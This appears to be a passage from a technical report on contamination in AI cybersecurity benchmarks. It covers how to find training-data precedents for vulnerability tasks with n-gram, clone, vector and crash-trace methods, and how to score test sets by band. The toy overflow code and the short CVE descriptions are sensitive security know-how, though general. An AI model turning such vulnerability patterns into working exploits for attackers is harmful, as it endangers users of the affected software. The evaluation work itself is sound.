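*LessLeak-Bench* (Zhou, Weyssow and colleagues, 2025) is the closest study to a search for vulnerabilities in training data. It searched the training data of the open model StarCoder for items from 83 software engineering benchmarks. A program flagged pairs of benchmark and training items that shared many two-word sequences, and experienced programmers decided which were real duplicates.

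Searches of training data found near-duplicates of very few items in the vulnerability collections. The highest rate was 1.7% (2 of 121), for SecurityEval, which tests whether models write secure code. The rate was 0.7% for a large collection of vulnerability repairs, 0.3% and 0.1% for two collections used to test vulnerability detection, and zero for several smaller sets.

These rates do not show that the vulnerabilities were unfamiliar to the model, because the same method found matches for only 0.4% of MBPP problems, far fewer than the other two searches found.

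| Search | Training data | MBPP exercises with a match |
|---|---|---|
| Zhou and colleagues: shared two-word sequences, checked by people | StarCoder's data, taken from the Stack | 0.4% |
| Riddell and colleagues: text and structure of short passages | Python files from the Stack | 20.8% |
| Spiesberger and colleagues: vectors, judged by language models | Part of Olmo 3's data | 100% |

The gap between the three teams' results is too large to ignore, although they used different selections of MBPP exercises and different definitions of a match. The first two searches used data from the same collection. Zhou's team compared each benchmark item with whole training samples, while Riddell's team compared each item with passages of the same length. A short function is only a small part of a long file, so comparing it with the whole file can miss an exact copy. Many vulnerable functions are in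 long files.

The Stack also contains only code under permissive licences, which excludes the Linux kernel. Training data drawn from more of the public internet could include much more of the code in these collections. Because Zhou and colleagues searched code files, they would have missed most advisories and write-ups, which explain what is wrong with the code.

Security texts also pose a problem for vector searches. Weerawardhena, Kassianik and colleagues (2025), in *Llama-3.1-FoundationAI-SecurityLLM-8B-Instruct Technical Report*, searched public training datasets for questions from security quizzes. By vector similarity, 28% of one 500-question quiz seemed to have a match in the dataset Tülu 3. After a language model reviewed the matches, the figure fell to 0.6%. The researchers suggest that shared technical vocabulary makes vectors similar even when the content differs. Two reports about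 buffer overflows, for example, use many of the same terms, though the bugs may have little else in common.

Their method did find known duplicates. Another dataset, Primus-Reasoning, was built partly from the security benchmark CTIBench, and the reviewed search matched about three-quarters of the items in two CTIBench tasks. But the quizzes test knowledge about security, so these results provide little evidence about exploits.

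Duplicates can also arise inside a single collection. *Vulnerability Detection with Code Language Models* (2024) describes code changes that fixed the same CVE in several functions in the same way. Random splits put some of these functions in the training set and others in the test set. The study did not examine the models' pretraining data.

CTF write-ups may be the easiest place to begin a proper search for near-duplicates. The write-ups that Zhuo and colleagues collected for training are a tiny amount of text compared with the data for Olmo 3, and He and colleagues call for standard ways to keep training and test challenges apart.

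The percentages for MBPP and CodeForces are not estimates for CTFs or CVEs. Beginners' challenges may be closer to MBPP, because so many people have explained the same few techniques. Complete duplicates are probably much rarer for complicated kernel bugs, since even an attacker with a write-up of the right technique must still find the flaw and adapt the technique to it.

Using test problems published after the cutoff would also rule out some kinds of duplicate. About a quarter of the CodeForces pairs were copies or rewordings of the test problem, and most of those could not have existed before it. The much larger group that shared only an algorithm with the test problem could have been years older.

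## Similarity measures for flagging near-duplicates

Evaluators can't search the training data of most models, but they can compare each test item with public material from before the cutoff. This requires a similarity measure, and security researchers have built many, mostly to find copies of vulnerable code or to sort crashes. The easiest ones to run compare text, and they miss many of the precedents that would help a model. Comparing the flaws in the code and how attackers exploit them is more informative but takes judgement, so evaluators also have to check how often those judgements are wrong.

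### Shared words and names

An n-gram is a run of n consecutive words or symbols. If A and B are the sets of n-grams in two texts, two common measures are

Jaccard similarity = |A ∩ B| / |A ∪ B|

containment of A in B = |A ∩ B| / |A|

where |A| is the number of different n-grams in A, A ∩ B contains those found in both texts, and A ∪ B those found in at least one. Containment works better for finding a short piece of code in a long file, because the rest of the file doesn't lower the score.

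The invented image viewer can serve as an example. Years ago, its maintainers learned that this function copies n bytes into a 256-byte space without checking that they fit:

```c
void read_palette(char *src, unsigned n) {
    char table[256];
    memcpy(table, src, n);
}
```

They fixed it by adding the line `if (n > 256) return;` before the copy. After the model's cutoff, a researcher reports the same missing check in another function, which copies the bytes with a loop:

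```c
void load_block(char *in, unsigned len) {
    char buf[256];
    for (unsigned i = 0; i < len; i++)
        buf[i] = in[i];
}
```

One way to compare the two functions by hand is to list each pair of neighbouring words between the outer braces, ignoring punctuation. The old function becomes "char table 256 memcpy table src n", which has 6 pairs. The new one has 13 pairs and shares none with the old one, so the Jaccard similarity is 0.

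Many tools normalise the names first. If every parameter is replaced with FPARAM and every local variable with LVAR, the old function becomes "char LVAR 256 memcpy LVAR FPARAM FPARAM". It still has 6 different pairs, and the new function now has 10. The two functions share "char LVAR", "LVAR 256" and "LVAR FPARAM", so the similarity is 3 / (6 + 10 − 3) = 0.23.

| Compared with the old vulnerable function | New vulnerable function | Old function after the fix |
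|---|---|---|
| Word pairs as written | 0 / 19 = 0 | 5 / 11 = 0.45 |
| Word pairs with normalised names | 3 / 13 = 0.23 | 5 / 11 = 0.45 |
| Same missing check | Yes | No |

By both text measures, the safe function is more similar to the old vulnerable function than the new vulnerable one is. A fix often changes a single line, while a programmer who makes the same mistake elsewhere may write every line differently. Normalising names helps most when the names are the only difference. If the new function had also used `memcpy` in the same layout, its score would have risen from 0.09 to 1.

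Developers still use long n-grams to clean security data. *MiST* (2026), a paper on training a cybersecurity model, applies a 13-gram filter at each stage. Its full set of filters removes about 3.8% of the candidate samples. A 13-gram filter should catch a copied advisory but would miss the precedent in the example.

Names in code can also matter more for recognising a vulnerability than for working on it. In *CheckerBench* (2026), agents write programs that detect known kinds of vulnerability. The researchers reworded 100 tasks, then also replaced the names in the code. The share of tasks in which the model recalled the exact CVE fell from 10% to 1% in one comparison and from 8% to 1% in another, but success fell by only 2 to 3 percentage points overall. The drop could still be large among the few tasks the model had recognised.

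### Copied functions

Kim, Woo and colleagues distinguish four types of code clone in *VUDDY*. Type 1 is an exact copy. Type 2 has different names, data types, comments or spacing. Type 3 also has statements added, removed or rearranged. Type 4 does the same job with different code, as the loop and `memcpy` do in the example.

The search tool *ReDeBug*, by Jang, Agrawal and Brumley, is designed to search large amounts of code. It removes comments and extra spaces, slides a window of n tokens (usually four) over the code, and measures how much of the old buggy code a file contains. When the bug is a missing check, there is no buggy line to search for, so ReDeBug searches for the lines around the place where the patch added the check.

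With 376 security patches, ReDeBug found 15,546 unpatched copies of buggy code in about 2.1 billion lines. One patch only changed `!=` to `<` in Expat, a program that reads XML files, and the same buggy code was in another 386 places. Jang and colleagues had confirmed 145 of the copies as real bugs when they published, and some of the rest may be harmless where they are.

VUDDY compares whole functions. It replaces the names of parameters, variables, data types and called functions with placeholders, removes spaces and comments, and converts everything to lower case. For example, `return a + b;` becomes `returnfparam+fparam;`, which is 20 characters long. VUDDY stores this length with a hash, a short code calculated from the text. Two functions match only if both values are the same. This makes searching fast, but almost any other change to the code prevents a match.

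Kim and colleagues made their measure this strict because a small change can remove a vulnerability. Developers fixed one Linux bug, CVE-2015-7550, just by reordering some statements. A looser measure would treat the fixed and vulnerable versions as the same code. But an evaluator looking for precedents would miss too many with a measure this strict.

*Recurring Vulnerability Detection* (Cao, Wu and colleagues, 2025) tested five search tools on 4,569 repeated vulnerabilities in C and C++ programs. Of these, 28% were exact copies, 9% differed only in names, and 63% differed in other ways. VUDDY found 85% of the exact copies, 66% of the renamed ones and 28% of the rest. Another tool found 64% of the rest, the most of the five, but more than half of its reports were wrong.

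These results are probably too favourable. The team built the collection by running the same five tools, checking their reports by hand, and then looking for the confirmed bugs in earlier and later versions of each program. The collection would therefore miss any repeat that no tool recognised in any version. In addition, 87% of the collection comes from other releases of the same project, where bugs are easier to match than in unrelated programs. Only 36 of the 4,569 repeats shared the original flaw's logic without reusing any code.

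### Signatures of the flaw and its fix

A tool can avoid some false matches by describing the flaw and the fix separately. *MVP* uses program slicing to keep only the statements connected to a patch's changed lines, and produces one signature for the vulnerability and another for the patch. It flags a function that matches the vulnerability's signature but lacks the patch's. In the example, it would not flag the repaired colour-table function, because that function contains the new length check.

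Later tools compare how data moves through a program. *RecurScan* (2024) represents the values in PHP code as symbolic expressions and compares these, together with the conditions on them. It used 184 known patches to find 232 unknown vulnerabilities in 200 web applications. Of these, 174 received new CVE identifiers, even though each resembled an already patched flaw. Cao and Li's *VulPA* used rules written from 34 CVEs to find 90 new vulnerabilities in 26 Java applications, compared with 13 for existing tools. About 24% of its reports were false.

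An evaluator can use such tools to check the vulnerable code of each test item against signatures from pre-cutoff patches. A match is good evidence of a precedent, but finding no match is only weak evidence that the flaw is new, because these tools cover only certain languages and kinds of flaw and miss many repeats even among those.

### Vector similarity

Vectors can connect items that share few words, and they work for write-ups and advisories as well as code. Their main weakness is that the score, usually cosine similarity, has no fixed meaning. In *Hunting Vulnerability Variants in AI Infra*, Dong, Chen and colleagues (2026) compared the introductory documentation of seven programs for training AI models. The median similarity was 0.88, although they did not consider the programs near-duplicates.

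For each of eight vulnerabilities, the team also compared a description written by people with one written by a language model. The similarity scores ranged from 0.81 to 0.95, and three of the eight were below 0.88. These are different kinds of text, so the numbers aren't strictly comparable, but they suggest that a threshold chosen for one kind of document can fail badly on another.

Vectors are therefore more useful for ranking candidates than for deciding whether two items are near-duplicates. Spiesberger and colleagues used vectors to rank candidates and a language model to judge them.

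### Crash traces

When a program crashes, a diagnostic tool can print a stack trace, which lists the functions that were running, starting with the one that crashed. Fuzzing tools often treat two crashes as the same bug if the top few functions match. Wang and colleagues removed some repeated items from CyberGym by looking for similar crash paths.

Comparing stack traces can split one bug into many. *Evaluating Fuzz Testing* (2018) compared the top three functions in each trace for crashes in cxxfilt, a program that decodes names in compiled C++ code. Counting each distinct trace as a separate bug would have overstated the number of bugs about a hundredfold, although all 568 crashing inputs for one bug had the same trace. Traces can also merge different bugs that crash in the same place. *FirmReBugger* (2026) describes both errors in tests of firmware, the software built into devices.

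Ding and Wu (2026), in *On the Reliability of CyberGym Evaluation*, used crash traces and a review of the cause to check whether proofs of concept (PoCs) triggered the intended bug, which they defined as the one behind the benchmark's own crash report. They checked this because CyberGym accepts any PoC that crashes the unpatched program but not the patched one.

They gave each crash a signature made up of the error type and the top three functions belonging to the program itself. If the signature matched that of the reference crash, they counted the PoC as a hit. Otherwise, a language model read both reports and the source code and decided whether the two crashes had the same cause, such as the same missing check, but crashing in the same function was not enough to count.

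The model under test, Zhipu AI's GLM-5.3, passed 1,286 of the 1,507 tasks (85.3%).

| What the passing PoC triggered | Tasks |
|---|---|
| The intended bug, by matching signature | 782 |
| The intended bug, by review of the cause | 405 |
| A different bug | 89 |
| Too little evidence to tell | 10 |

Counting only the intended bug lowers the pass rate to 78.8%. If the reviews are right, the crash signature alone would have missed about a third of the hits. But nobody has checked the verdicts by hand, and the signature may also have matched some wrong bugs.

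One of the 89 was in HarfBuzz, a library that arranges text. The intended bug was in the code that reads tables for substituting characters, but GLM-5.3's file contained no such table. The file instead caused a crash in code that reads another font format and failed to check an index. The attempt passed because the patched version also happened to fix that bug.

A similarity search on the listed bug may therefore find a precedent that is irrelevant to the model's success. Evaluators need to identify the bug the model used and search for precedents of that bug.

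They also need to check the description they search from. Ding and Wu found 110 tasks in which the description and patch both pointed to a different bug from the reference crash. GLM-5.3 passed 70 of these, and 28 of its PoCs for those 70 triggered something other than the intended bug.

The audit also turned up possible sources of future near-duplicates. In 178 tasks, the supposedly patched version still contained the same mistake on another code path. In OpenSC, which handles smart cards, developers had corrected a loop that read past the end of a record but missed a similar loop in a neighbouring function. They fixed the second loop later.

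### Cause, trigger and solution

An evaluator can compare the substance of items directly by writing a short record of what the code does wrong in each, what an attacker has to control to trigger it, and which steps lead to the crash, exploit or flag. Both functions in the image viewer use a length from the file without checking it, and a length above 256 triggers the bug in each. The solutions are also the same, except that the attacker changes a different part of the file.

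Dong and colleagues use a similar standard for software that trains, serves and connects AI models. They call a vulnerability a variant of an earlier one if both have the same type of attacker input, the same type of dangerous operation, and the same triggering conditions on the path between them, even if the code differs.

For example, a user of LLaMA-Factory, a training program, could supply the address of a malicious add-on for a model. The program loaded the file unsafely, which let the attacker run code (CVE-2025-53002). The team found the same flaw in another program, ms-swift, whose web interface put the address into a command that started a separate program, which then loaded the file unsafely. A tool that follows function calls from the input to the loading step would stop at the command, but someone who knew the LLaMA-Factory bug would have a good idea of what to look for.

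The team collected 688 software projects and 251 public vulnerabilities, 232 of which had enough detail to compare triggers. Several patterns recurred across projects. For example, 11 vulnerabilities in seven projects let attackers make a server fetch an address of their choice. The team did not estimate what share of all the vulnerabilities were variants, and some of these patterns may be hardly narrower than a bug class.

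Dong and colleagues then built InfraScope, which takes a known vulnerability and searches other projects for variants. Given eight known vulnerabilities and 20 projects to search, it reported 31 candidates, and the researchers accepted 24 of them (77%). Given the same vulnerabilities, Anthropic's coding agent Claude Code made 25 correct reports and 39 false ones.

InfraScope found only 35% of the 69 vulnerabilities that at least one of three tools found. This figure is a poor measure of how reliably triggers can be compared, because InfraScope often reached its limit of three rounds per project before opening the relevant file. Some of the 69 may also not have been variants, since the other tools searched more loosely for the same type of vulnerability. An evaluator's task is easier in one respect, because the evaluator already knows the new bug and only has to find its precedent.

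Root cause alone is often too coarse a standard, since two bugs can share a cause but require very different amounts of work. The scale below also accounts for the solution, with examples from this and earlier sections.

| Band | What the old solution provides | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Near-duplicate | Nearly all the steps | Hundred Finance and Onyx |
| Close variant | The cause and trigger, but not the location or exact path | LLaMA-Factory and ms-swift |
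| Partial precedent | One useful idea or technique | CVE-2021-40444 and Follina |
| Same class or less | Only general knowledge | Overflows in two unrelated programs |

### A procedure for a post-cutoff test set

No benchmark appears to have applied such a scale to all its items, but the separate steps are well established.

1. Collect CVE entries, patches and write-ups from before the cutoff, and record when each became public. Models with different cutoffs need different collections.
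2. For each test item, retrieve the closest older documents by several measures, such as normalised code, vectors of the descriptions and signatures of old patches. Keep the top results from each, because they miss different precedents.
3. Have a language model or an expert place each pair in a band, without knowing which items the tested models solved.
4. Check a sample by hand, including items for which the search found nothing.
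5. Report the score and the number of items in each band, along with the overall score.

In their study of patch history, Wu and colleagues could confirm a fix for only about one in seven CVEs. For most of the others, an evaluator would have just a description. Even a confirmed patch can mix the security fix with unrelated changes, or add a check far from the dangerous operation, so comparing changed lines alone can miss the flaw that the patch fixes.

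The fourth step needs more than a few spot checks. Ding and Wu had a language model classify the materials of every CyberGym task twice. The two rounds agreed on 92.9% of tasks, but this is weak evidence of accuracy, since the same model with the same instructions can repeat its mistakes. Two people then independently reviewed 90 of the tasks on which the rounds had agreed, without seeing the model's labels, which led to two corrections.

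The reviewers found no errors among the 40 sampled tasks that the model had found consistent. When a check of n items finds no errors, the true error rate could still be as high as about 3/n, which is 7.5% here. Similarly, if an evaluator checks 40 unflagged items and finds no precedents, up to about 7.5% of unflagged items could still have one. Even that conclusion holds only if the reviewers searched for precedents themselves, because rechecking the pairs that the software retrieved would not reveal a precedent it had missed.

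Expert checking is slow but feasible for a small test set. Cao and colleagues spent about 2,000 hours building and checking roughly 9,000 cases, or about 13 minutes per case. At that rate, checking five candidates for each of 100 items would take about 110 hours. It could take longer, since most of their cases compared versions of one program.

### Scores by band

Suppose an evaluator tests a model on 100 post-cutoff tasks and flags those in the top two bands.

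| Group | Tasks | Solved | Success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 60 | 30 | 50% |
| Unflagged | 40 | 8 | 20% |
| All | 100 | 38 | 38% |

The overall success rate of 38% describes neither group well, and it is nearly twice the rate on tasks without a close precedent. The gap of 30 percentage points between the groups is unlikely to be due to chance, but its 95% interval runs from about 12 to 48 points. Two groups may be all that the data can support, because dividing the tasks among four bands would leave about 25 in each, and a success rate of 50% on 25 tasks is uncertain by about 20 points either way.

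Mistakes in the judgements usually make the groups look more alike. Let p be the share of flagged tasks that really have a close precedent, and q the share of unflagged tasks that do. If the model solves a share v of the tasks with a precedent and u of those without, the success rates are

flagged: pv + (1 − p)u

unflagged: qv + (1 − q)u

and the gap between them is (p − q)(v − u).

With perfect judgements, p is 1 and q is 0, so the observed gap equals the real one. Suppose that 12 of the 60 flagged tasks have no close precedent and that the search missed precedents for 12 of the 40 unflagged tasks. Then p is 0.8, q is 0.3, and the observed gap is only half the real one. Solving the two equations gives a success rate of 62% on tasks with a precedent and 2% on tasks without. The table above is therefore consistent with almost no ability to work without precedents, although it seemed to show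 a fair ability.

This correction assumes that judging errors are unrelated to success. They may well be related, because a subtle precedent that the judge overlooks could also be one the tested model can't use. The correction also requires good estimates of p and q. If people check only 20 tasks from each group and find precedents for 16 and 6, the estimated gap could be anywhere from 39 points to an impossible value above 100. For a set of 100 tasks, checking them all makes more sense.

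### When flagged items are easier

The flagged tasks may also be easier for reasons unrelated to their precedents. Simple mistakes tend to be common, and common mistakes have more write-ups. Similarly, Spiesberger and colleagues found duplicates more often for easy CodeForces problems.

Difficulty could explain the whole gap in the example, even if the precedents made no difference. Suppose 45 of the flagged tasks are easy but only 12 of the unflagged ones are. If the model solves two-thirds of the easy tasks in each group and none of the hard ones, it solves 30 flagged tasks and 8 unflagged ones, as in the table.

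Evaluators can compare flagged and unflagged tasks of similar difficulty, judged for instance by how long experts need for them. They should also compare tasks of the same kind, because one kind can make up most of a sample. In *Evaluating Coding Agents on Kernel Exploit Generation*, 13 of the 16 post-cutoff combinations of agent, model and task involve writing to a chosen memory address in Windows.

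An older model can again serve as a control if its cutoff came before the precedents appeared. If it also does much better on the flagged tasks, those tasks are probably easier.

### Thresholds and the choice of items

Whether to flag the close variants depends on what the evaluator wants to learn. An evaluator testing whether a model can work without precedents should flag them, even though this will also set aside some original items. If the aim is to find out whether the model is repeating known solutions, the evaluator should flag only near-duplicates. Jang and colleagues likewise say that their similarity threshold has no single right value.

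Evaluators should choose the threshold before they see the scores, or they may pick the one that gives the most striking gap. They could set it using a separate group of pairs that experts have already labelled, then show how the result changes with a stricter and a looser threshold. Adding older documents to the collection can only raise the similarity to the closest one or leave it unchanged, so two test sets are comparable only if the evaluators searched similar collections.

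A flag means that a precedent was publicly available, but the developer may have filtered it out of the training data, or the model may have learned nothing from it. An unflagged item may still have a precedent in data that outsiders can't see, such as licensed material or exercises generated by another model. Evaluators who are unsure of the cutoff can repeat the search with a later date and count how many more items they flag.

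Removing flagged items makes sense when two items in a benchmark are nearly the same, since keeping both would count one skill twice. Luo and colleagues removed repeated attack patterns from LiveCVEBench. But removing every item with an older precedent makes the test less realistic, because many real vulnerabilities have one. In the example, it would also leave only 40 tasks, with a success rate that could plausibly be anywhere from 8% to 32%.

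If the evaluator keeps the flagged items and labels them, others can weight the groups to suit their purpose. For example, if 41% of the bugs someone cares about were close variants, as in Google's 2022 zero-day data, the expected success rate would be 0.41 × 50% + 0.59 × 20%, or about 32%. This assumes that the evaluator and Google define close variants similarly and that the test items are otherwise typical.

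### Testing whether the old solution helps

All of these measures are meant to predict whether knowing an old solution would help with the new item. An evaluator can test this by giving the nearest old solution to a weaker model that rarely solves the item alone. If the model then succeeds, the old solution supplied much of what the model was missing.

The test needs a control because any worked example might help the model organise its work. Suppose a model solves an item in 1 of 20 attempts on its own, in 2 of 20 with an unrelated solution of similar length, and in 14 of 20 with the nearest solution. The content of the nearest solution clearly matters. If the model had also succeeded in 12 attempts with the unrelated solution, it would mostly have needed an example of how to proceed.

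The earlier experiment with kernel patches suggests that this can work, because a patch for a similar bug greatly improved most models' ability to recognise the new one. However, the models only had to tell vulnerable code from fixed code, and writing an exploit takes many more steps.

A failure is harder to interpret, because the weaker model might understand the old solution but be unable to use the necessary tools. In the CTF-Dojo experiment, DeepSeek-V3 gained little even from write-ups of the challenges it was attempting. Evaluators could check for this by first giving the weaker model the item's own solution. If the model still fails, it is too weak to test for precedents.

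A helper model's success can overstate how much the precedent helped the model being tested, because a solution in the prompt may help much more than one read in training. The result is closer to an upper limit on how much the precedent could help a model of the same ability as the helper. A stronger model may make better use of a vague precedent, so evaluators should repeat the check with more than one helper model, at least for the items that account for most of the score.
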